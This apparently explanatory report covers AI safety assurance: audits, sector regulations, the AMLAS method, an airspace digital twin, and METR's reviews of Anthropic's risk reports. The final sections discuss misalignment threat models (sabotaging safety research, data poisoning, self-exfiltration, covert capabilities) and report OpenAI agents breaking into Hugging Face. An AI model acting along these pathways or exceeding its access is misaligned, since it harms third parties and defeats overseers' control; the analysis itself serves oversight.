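Under the accord, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's safety controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legal requirements. Desai criticises it for not specifying who qualifies as a reviewer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these points unspecified.

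In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would set up its own safety team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording could blur the auditor's role, because an auditor who does the daily monitoring is part of the operation and can't independently judge whether the monitoring works.

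The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The companies have to hire auditors by December, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that no date is set for finishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a report due years later.

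SB 53 relies on disclosure. Ziosi and colleagues describe its logic as trusting companies to design their own precautions and publish the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Large developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can comply by saying so, and the public at least learns that there was no outside check.

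The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena points out that developers still make many of the judgements behind the evidence. For example, when OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, and another developer could count refusals as failures. If the office sees only the scores, it can't compare the two models, so it has to ask how each developer counted refusals.

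Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers arrange their own outside evaluations if they can find a qualified evaluator. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, so the state will have to decide whether an auditor paid by the developer can qualify.

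## What do regulated sectors ask for when a system contains AI?

The town council's reviewer can draw on existing standards. Regulators were approving cars, aircraft, medical devices and weapons long before any of them contained a neural network, and many have now written down what they expect when one does. Nobody can fully specify what a learned component should do, so regulators ask for evidence about its data, training and behaviour in tests. They differ over how much they let AI control and whether it may change after approval.

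A United Nations forum approved the main new rules for road vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Two published standards partly overlap with these rules: UL 4600, for the safety cases of autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning, and an industry committee is drafting a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The table's defence entries come from JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, and the 2025 framework by Kapusta and colleagues.

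| Sector | Claim to be shown | Evidence expected | Who examines it | After a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road vehicles (UN rules) | The system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human | Audited safety management, a safety case, simulation, track tests and road trials | An approval authority or designated assessor | The manufacturer monitors the vehicles, reports safety problems and updates its hazard analysis |
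| Aviation (EASA, ED-324) | The learned component meets its requirements, with more rigour where failure would do more harm | Data requirements, training records, tests on separate data | The aviation authority | The developer repeats the affected work; the component may not learn in service |
| Medical devices (FDA) | The device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Tests on patients' data kept apart from the training data, with results for relevant groups | FDA staff | The manufacturer may make changes agreed in advance; other significant changes need a new application |
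| US defence (2025 framework) | The system does its job without unacceptable risks | Whatever the programme's assurance plan specifies | The stakeholders named in the plan | Reassessment at intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear |
| UK defence (JSP 936) | The AI is dependable and meets the ministry's ethical principles | Tests, with safety, legal and ethical assessments | Accountable senior officials, at a higher level for greater risks | Review throughout the system's life |

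### Which of these documents bind anyone?

Most of the documents are voluntary or unfinished.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UL 4600 | Published, first in 2020 | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| UN Regulation on automated driving (draft No. 185) | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Not yet |
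| UN global technical regulation | Approved in June 2026 | Only where a country puts it into its own law |
| EASA's AI guidance and specifications | Guidance issued in 2024, specifications proposed in November 2025 | No, an applicant may propose another way to comply |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | No |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final since December 2024 | No, but a plan the FDA has authorised binds the manufacturer |
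| US defence framework | Proposal, April 2025 | No |
| JSP 936 | Issued in November 2024 | Yes, inside the ministry, and on suppliers through contracts |

The UN needed two road instruments because countries approve cars in different ways. The UN Regulation suits the European system, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft Regulation on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth object. The EU already has its own binding regulation for fully automated vehicles, which also requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use (EUR-Lex).

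The global technical regulation is for countries with either system. NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US position. But the law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a requirement to present a convincing argument is neither specific nor objective.

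### Roads: an argument without a pass mark

The UN rules are the closest of these to the shuttle's safety case. A manufacturer must submit claims, arguments and evidence to an approval authority or a designated assessor, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

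*UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, from Connected Automated Driving, gives the benchmark as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a marginal claim with no figure for the baseline. It is also stricter than a comparison with ordinary drivers, some of whom are tired or drunk, so Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't settle whether Waymo meets it. The draft, as quoted by Sidley, also requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No amount of testing could prove that a system meets this requirement, though one collision would refute it. In practice the authority has to decide which risks are unreasonable.

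Two authorities could therefore reach different decisions on the same safety case. The 1958 treaty behind the UN Regulation relies on countries recognising each other's approvals, so a manufacturer has some incentive to apply to the most lenient authority. The same problem arises when the shuttle company chooses its own reviewer.

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 can make the authorities' decisions more consistent by giving everyone the same list of questions, though neither sets an acceptable collision rate. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address, including hazards a team might overlook, and calls for measurements in service that would show if a claim stopped being true. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components in more detail, including how engineers specify, collect and check the data.

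### Aviation: keeping AI away from the most critical jobs

Aviation deals with uncertainty about learned components by limiting what they may do. Engineers give each aircraft function a development assurance level from A to E, according to how bad a failure would be. Level A is for failures that could cause a crash with many deaths, and level C is for failures that might injure people or greatly increase the crew's workload. According to the drafting committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard applies only at level C or below. It also covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and the model must stop learning before it enters service.

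If the shuttle were an aircraft, its vision software would be too critical for this standard, because missing a pedestrian can kill someone. The radar brake might bring the software within the limit, so the limit gives designers a reason to include simple backups like this one.

The committee's slides treat safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds, with some errors accepted. This is reasonable if the most dangerous conditions, such as the last minute before landing, have their own thresholds.

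In August 2025 the committee was aiming to finish the standard in June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027. The first issue doesn't cover information security, so an applicant could follow all of it and still have no evidence about protection against attackers.

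EASA's guidance uses a different scale, based on how people and AI share the work. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work with one as a team, and level 3 systems act with little or no supervision. The 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2. In the usual V-shaped development process, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The guidance extends the V into a W by adding steps in which developers check the data and the trained model before they build the model into the aircraft's software and test it again.

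### Medicine and defence: comparing and combining

The FDA asks for a safety assurance case for infusion pumps, but most medical AI reaches the American market when its manufacturer shows that it is *substantially equivalent* to a device already on sale. Small declines could then add up across successive comparisons, as with the five generations of shuttle. American law partly prevents this for devices that change under a plan agreed in advance. A competitor must compare its device with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a later version that the original manufacturer changed on its own.

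In defence, Kapusta and colleagues want to combine reviews that separate offices now carry out. In their example, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether an enemy could put up a printed pattern that makes the robot's vision system steer it into people, so the unsafe robot passes both reviews.

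Under the framework, programmes are expected to reuse existing test reports in one assurance case, which should save time and expose gaps. But the framework doesn't specify who does the review, so a programme could appoint reviewers who want the system fielded quickly. JSP 936 assigns responsibility more firmly by naming accountable roles and sending riskier projects to more senior decision makers, though these people are still part of the ministry that wants to use the system.

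### AMLAS, stage by stage

None of these sectors' rules gives engineers a ready-made safety argument for a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published in 2021 by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, provides one. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument, and together these form a safety case for the learned component.

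| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's designers gave it, in a defined environment | System hazard analysis, description of the component and its surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements on the model capture what the system needs from it | Derivation of the requirements, expert review, simulation |
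| 3. Data | The data are good enough to train and test the model against those requirements | Data requirements, a log of how the team collected the data, checks of the data |
| 4. Training | The team developed the model suitably, and it meets its requirements on internal tests | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers haven't seen | Independent test results, sometimes a formal proof |
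| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system | Integration tests, a log of errors, monitoring in use |

Suppose the shuttle company applies AMLAS to its vision software. At the first stage it takes a requirement from the system's safety case: the software must recognise anyone who steps into the shuttle's path in time for the brake to work. The environment is route R in daylight.

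The second stage turns this into a requirement that a model can pass or fail. Suppose people step into the shuttle's path 200 times per million kilometres. The company already claims that the brake fails less than once in 1,000 times, so brake failures would cause at most 0.2 collisions per million kilometres. If the vision software also misses fewer than one person in 1,000, it would add at most another 0.2. The total of 0.4 is within the limit of 0.5 for collisions in which the shuttle drives into someone.

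The requirement has to be set per person, not per image. If a person comes into the camera's view at 30 metres and the shuttle needs nine metres to stop, the model has about 2.5 seconds to recognise them, or 25 images at ten a second. Its errors across those images aren't independent, because a dark coat against a dark hedge looks much the same in every one. A model that misses people in 10% of images could therefore miss the same person in all 25, which would almost never happen if the errors were independent. So the company requires the model to recognise a person before the nine-metre point in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters.

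At the third stage the company specifies its data. Under AMLAS, the data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For example, footage from a sunny Californian suburb isn't very relevant to route R, and footage without wheelchairs is incomplete. The company divides its recordings into three sets: one to train the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one that it keeps from the developers until verification.

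Balance requires a lot of data. To show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is within the limit of one in 1,000, the company needs a verification set of 2,995 encounters without a miss, the same number as for the brake. If 1% of those encounters involve wheelchair users, there are only about 30 of them. Even if the model misses none of those 30, the company can rule out only miss rates above 9.5% for wheelchair users at the same confidence. The model could meet its overall requirement while missing one wheelchair user in 20. To support the same claim for wheelchair users, the company would need 2,995 encounters with them.

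The fourth stage covers training. The developers record which models they tried, why they chose one and how it performed on the internal tests. Because they can repeat these tests as often as they like, they gradually fit the model to them. So at the fifth stage, people who didn't train the model test it on data the company held back. If the model fails and the developers study the failures, they can't treat the same recordings as unseen in the next test.

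In the sixth stage, the company puts the model into the shuttle, where the windscreen may be dirty and the computer may drop images when it gets hot. The company repeats important tests in the vehicle and checks during service that the shuttle is still in the conditions the data covered. If there is fog, the shuttle should detect it and slow down or stop, even if the model's confidence appears high.

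AMLAS makes it easy to find the source of a problem, because each requirement is linked to specific data and tests. But the first stage takes the system's safety requirements as given, so a company that has overlooked a hazard can follow AMLAS and still produce a tidy argument for a model that doesn't address it. The York group has a companion method for the whole system. The AMLAS guidance was written mainly for supervised learning that ends before deployment, so it suits the shuttle's vision software much better than a model that keeps learning.

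### The digital twin of UK airspace

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an assurance case that is still being built. The case is for a *digital twin*, a simulation that uses data from the real thing it represents. The twin models the air traffic that controllers in London handle above 19,500 feet, and is mainly meant for training and testing AI agents that direct aircraft. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, is building the twin with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

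The main claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy means how closely the twin matches recorded data, and fidelity means how realistically it represents the airspace. The argument has four parts:

1. The data going into the twin are good enough.
2. The twin represents those data properly and can replay past flights.
3. It predicts where aircraft will go.
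4. It works properly with the AI agents.

Each part depends on the ones before it, and this order helps the team find the source of an error. The twin can replay a real flight without predicting anything, so any difference between the replay and the original record comes from how the twin represents the data. When the team then compares a prediction with the replay, any difference comes from the predictor.

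The data come from more than 20 million flights since 2016 and contain errors that look like valid records. For example, a controller may tell a pilot to descend when ready, but the system may record the instruction as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. Nobody could listen to millions of radio calls to correct this, so the team uses radar to measure how long each pilot waited and relabels the instructions accordingly.

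The twin also uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate traffic for training the agents. The team asked for scenarios with between 2 and 30 aircraft, averaged the results over ten artificial sectors of airspace, and required a perfect score. GPT-5 achieved it when an automatic check pointed out its mistakes, and came close without that help. But the test uses a simplified map with points 20 nautical miles apart, a spacing Keane and colleagues chose partly so that models could reasonably pass. Controllers must normally keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The perfect score therefore shows that GPT-5 follows instructions on a coarse map. The team still has to show that the traffic resembles real traffic, and it assumes that someone else has adequately checked how GPT-5 was trained.

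Keane and colleagues tested the predictor on descending Boeing 737-800s. Real aircraft of one type descend differently because their weights and pilots differ, so the predictor generates a range of descents. The team compared this range with real descents it had kept out of training. The simulated times to reach the bottom of the descent would have to shift by about 32 seconds on average to match the real distribution. At 2,000 feet a minute, an aircraft descends about 1,060 feet in that time, slightly more than the vertical separation. The figure compares whole groups of flights, so it doesn't mean that the twin misplaces each aircraft by that much, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

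Nobody has yet decided how accurate the predictions must be. For average predictions, the team's minimum standard is to beat the industry's usual model of aircraft performance. For the spread of predictions, it has no fixed threshold and starts by checking whether the distributions look similar and whether its own model is improving. Without a threshold, no result could show this part of the main claim to be false. The training flights date from July to September 2019, so the team would need other evidence for winter.

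Keane and colleagues acknowledge most of the remaining gaps. They don't yet claim that the twin is assured, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they need. The case doesn't cover security, and it leaves out safety because the twin is a research tool. The twin can't yet represent holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. An agent might therefore do very well in the twin without ever having practised using holding patterns, which are an ordinary tool for controllers.

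They also question their assumption that they can assure the twin separately from the agents. An agent trained in the twin may learn to exploit the twin's errors, for instance by relying on aircraft that always respond at once. The twin might be accurate enough for one agent but misleading for another. Using such an agent on live traffic may require a joint assurance case for the agent and the twin.

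Live data creates another problem because the team can check a prediction only after the aircraft has flown. Until then, the team has to infer present accuracy from past accuracy, and it would need evidence that this inference holds when the weather or traffic changes suddenly.

### What survives an update?

An assurance case describes a system at one point in time. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, the vocabulary standard, explicitly excludes assurance for services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis. This is inconvenient for AI because many developers deliver it as such a service. The shuttle company may want to send new vision software every fortnight, whereas a town that buys a bridge can keep the same one for decades.

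In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. But retraining may alter all of a network's weights, so a model that gets better at recognising cyclists may get worse at recognising children, even if nobody changed the data on children. The company would therefore normally have to repeat the verification tests each time it retrains the vision software.

The FDA has the most developed answer. Since December 2022, American law has let it authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a program that finds bleeding on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of bleeds on a fixed set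 of unseen scans and does no worse for any age group. If a version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also has to apply again before using the program on children for the first time, because that is a new use.

The FDA thus reviews the rule for accepting changes once, instead of reviewing every change. Its guidance allows for changes that a device makes automatically, whereas the draft aviation standard excludes learning in service. Keane and colleagues note that both EASA and its American counterpart consider real-time learning incompatible with current certification. But the FDA expects a manufacturer to set limits and tests for automatic changes in advance, so the two sectors differ less than they seem to.

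A rule that is good enough for one update may be too weak for many. Suppose one in ten of the shuttle company's new versions is worse than its limit, and the tests catch 95% of those. Each update then has a 0.5% chance of putting a bad version on the road. That may be tolerable with one update a year, but with 26, the chance of at least one bad version is about 12%. Frequent updates need stricter tests, or a quick way to notice a bad version and go back to the previous one.

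### Can a safety case update itself?

Some researchers want software to rebuild the assurance case whenever the system changes, and *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, by Xiaofei Zhao (not the Zhao at Wuhan University), proposes a way to do this. Each test result becomes a small digital record of the property tested, the measure, the score, the conditions and the evidence. The record also contains a fingerprint of the exact model or dataset, so nobody can pass off results from version 4.1 as evidence about version 4.2.

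Rules then combine the records as the parts are assembled. If a dataset contains no personal information, for example, its record can be a statement of that fact. A model trained on personal information might reveal it, so the model's record needs a score for how well it resists attempts to extract that information. When all the records are ready, a program compares them with a written policy and either releases the system or blocks it, replacing the usual human approval. Zhao's prototype blocked versions that broke its policy.

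The method would prevent many clerical mistakes, but the rules for combining records need as much scrutiny as any other argument. Zhao gives the example of two image models that vote, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 for accuracy under attack, and suggests the lower score as a cautious value for the pair. But if both models have to be right, 0.6 is the best case, and the pair's accuracy could be as low as 0.4 if the models make their errors on different images.

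An automatic check also can't show whether the policy still covers the right questions. If the council opens a cycle lane beside the hospital stop, every test of the shuttle's doors may still pass and the records will be up to date, but the hazard analysis will be wrong. Someone has to notice the lane and add a defeater.

The person reviewing a safety case may already have too much to read. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) cite an air traffic control system whose safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They warn that the effort of finding the argument can lead reviewers to check the presentation and neglect the reasoning. They had four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The models found some real faults, but they also reported some that didn't exist and often gave advice too general to use,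 so Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are far weaker than those of late 2026, so current models would probably do much better. The council should still avoid using the same model to write and review the safety case, because it might overlook the same hazard both times.

Even with help, a reviewer can keep up only if most updates affect a small part of the case. Suppose the shuttle's reviewer needs half a day for each of its 60 hazards. A full review takes 30 working days, and a company that updates every fortnight releases three new versions in that time. She can review 20 hazards in a fortnight. A new passenger display might affect only two, but new vision software might affect 35, which is more than she can review before the next update.

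The council could therefore set different rules for updating each part of the shuttle. It might let the company update the display whenever its automatic tests pass, and retrain the vision software twice a year under a plan the reviewer has approved. Any change to the radar brake would need her full review first, because the rest of the safety case relies on the brake when the vision software is wrong.

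## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety claims?

Unlike the shuttle company, which can explain how its brakes work, a company that builds general-purpose AI models has to make claims about a system that nobody fully understands and that it may replace within months. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues claim by claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The non-profit evaluator METR has reviewed parts of this report and several earlier ones.

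The 186-page August report covers three dangers: misaligned models doing harm on their own, models automating research, and models helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It describes the situation on 15 July 2026 and deals mainly with two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for voluntarily disclosing so much, but rejects several of its arguments.

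### How Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic lists eight *pathways* by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself out of the company, or undermine decisions in a government. The company divides misalignment into what it already knows about and what it doesn't. It then divides the unknown part into *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in narrow circumstances. For each of these,

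risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left after safeguards

Most of the report's eight claims are about one of these factors.

| Claim | Its part in the argument |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Supports most other claims, because it means that a misaligned model would probably be caught |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Harm from known misalignment |
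| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probability of pervasive misalignment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Harm from context-dependent misalignment |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Share of harm left after safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Share of harm left after safeguards |
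| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Says that the eight pathways are enough |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Covers misalignment that somebody causes on purpose |

Anthropic thinks these claims would justify rating the risk "very low", but it settles on "low" because it is unsure of its own reasoning.

Claim 7 serves the same purpose as the shuttle company's side-claim that there is no other kind of injury collision, and reviewers can challenge it in the same way. Anthropic's 2025 report listed nine pathways. The new list omits leaks that sabotage the developer, so somebody decided that this pathway no longer needed its own entry. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but that Anthropic relies on it too heavily, because the company wrote the list and then prepared answers to the items on it. The answers therefore show little about how the company would handle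 a danger it hadn't listed.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's argument could fail because its definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes and careless work, and the pathways it considers involve intentional harm. A model that damages safety research by accident may do as much harm as one that does so deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz points out that most of what went wrong at OpenAI around that time was incidental damage, including damage to the training process.

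### Testing Claim 3

A proper claim needs a property, a limit, a stated uncertainty, a period and conditions. The table checks Claim 3 for each of these, using the definitions that Mowshowitz quotes or paraphrases from the report.

| Part | What Anthropic provides | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property | A computation in the model that could influence its output, and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave | A way to observe it |
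| Limit | "Severe" means that it could contribute to a priority pathway, and "pervasive" that it occurs over a broad range of inputs | How large a contribution, and how broad a range |
| Uncertainty | "Very unlikely" | A probability |
| Period | The situation on 15 July 2026 | How long the finding stays valid |
| Conditions | Mythos 5 and Model 2, and misalignment that nobody engineered | A reminder in the claim itself that it depends on Claim 1 |

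The property is the hardest part of Claim 3 to confirm. Anthropic says that a misaligned computation need not be observable, and that fully understanding one might take tools that don't exist yet. This definition is honest, because a model's bad intentions would matter even if nobody could see them, but it means that nobody can confirm Claim 3 by observation. Researchers could still refute it, for instance by finding that the July version of Model 2 had been undermining safety research in many different tasks without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

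The date matters because of the word "unknown". If Anthropic discovered such behaviour in September, the misalignment would be known from then on and Claim 2 would have to cover it, but Claim 3 would still have been false in July. Without a fixed date, the company could move every such discovery from Claim 3 to Claim 2 and never have to admit that Claim 3 had been false.

"Very unlikely" also mixes the claim about the model with Anthropic's confidence in that claim. Model 2 either had severe pervasive misalignment on 15 July or it didn't, so the phrase describes Anthropic's confidence. A clearer version would state that neither model had any severe pervasive misalignment beyond what Anthropic had identified, and then give the company's confidence in that statement as a separate figure.

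The figure matters a great deal because the other two factors provide little reassurance. None of the claims puts an upper bound on the harm that unknown pervasive misalignment would cause if it existed, and Claim 6 is only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent that harm. If "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance, the safeguards reduce the risk by a factor of 2.5. Mowshowitz doubts even this, arguing that misalignment that has escaped notice has probably escaped the safeguards too. The reassurance therefore depends almost entirely on "very unlikely", which one reader might take to mean one in 20 and another one in 1,000, a 50-fold difference in risk.

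Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four sub-claims, each weaker than the claim itself. It judges unknown severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and also based on its alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour. It judges such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and also based on a look at how it trained these models.

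Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If "unlikely" means a 20% doubt and "somewhat unlikely" a 35% doubt, multiplying the four doubts (two of each) gives about 0.5%, or very unlikely. But the reasons share a weakness, because Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. If there is a 5% chance of that, and the four reasons together would then leave a 20% doubt, the overall doubt triples to about 1.5% (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.005).

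A company could make its claim testable by replacing the hidden property with an action. It might claim that during the second half of 2026, in its internal coding work, Model 2 deliberately takes a step along one of the eight pathways in fewer than one in a million tasks. If checkers examined three million tasks and found no such step, that would support the claim at 95% confidence, provided that they could recognise every one. If they could recognise only half, they would need to examine six million tasks. A reviewer could check this claim, though it covers much less than Claim 3 because it is limited to one kind of work and to what the model does.

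### METR's reviews from October 2025 to May 2026

METR first reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed Claude Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1. The report was partly practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible, partly because Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.

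METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the reviewers saw over about two months. They read the full, unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the alignment assessment, and evidence on whether Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability.

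To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen what their employer had written. This is a good method because those employees will probably contradict the written answers if something is wrong. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very small sample.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. The company also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR thought they were small and mostly justified, and named the few that affected its assessment.

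METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident in places. In particular, the company's evidence that its auditors could catch misaligned models came from trials on models whose bad behavior was broad, common and surprising. METR wasn't surprised that auditors had noticed this behavior and said the trials revealed little about detecting subtler or rarer misalignment. In the August 2026 report, such trials therefore bear on Claim 3, about widespread misalignment, but give hardly any support to Claim 4, about the narrow kind.

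The review also led Anthropic to correct a claim about its training. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor.

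METR (2026) published its next review, of a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, on 12 March. METR again read an unredacted version and other non-public material, and it also used its own measurements of the model. Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately and published both reviews with an account of the differences. Readers can therefore see how the review influenced the report, which the second review alone would not have shown.

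In a February report, Anthropic claimed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument covered only full automation, but AI that greatly speeds up human researchers could be dangerous well before it replaces them.

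METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because, by May, Opus 4.6 had been in use for some time, METR had tested it, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a whole field of research. Given only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. As with the shuttle's doors, the argument failed but the conclusion held, so a reviewer should report on the two separately. Someone who read only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would have missed the main finding, that the argument failed. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was published in an updated form to cover the changes.

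### October 2026: the same conclusion for a different reason

METR's 20 October review covers the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had less information than METR had in 2025, when Anthropic answered a checklist and follow-up questions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

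The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its oversight was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

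Anthropic and METR agree that the product in the formula is small, but for different reasons. Anthropic relies heavily on a small probability that pervasive misalignment exists, while METR relies on how little harm the present models could do. METR's reason will stop holding sooner. Making a model more capable may be harmless if it isn't misaligned, but if it has been safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, each improvement makes it less safe. Anthropic's own reports show this happening. In 2025, the company's first claim was that Opus 4 was generally unreliable on long, complex tasks. The August 2026 list has no such claim, and its first claim covers only a narrower set of covert abilities.

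A town council in a similar position might accept a shuttle with untested steering because it can't go faster than walking pace. That would be sensible as long as the approval lapsed when the company fitted a bigger motor.

### November 2026: more access and more redactions

In its most thorough investigation, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models twice as fast has half as much time between one level of capability and the next to notice problems.

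METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw performance data for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

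METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

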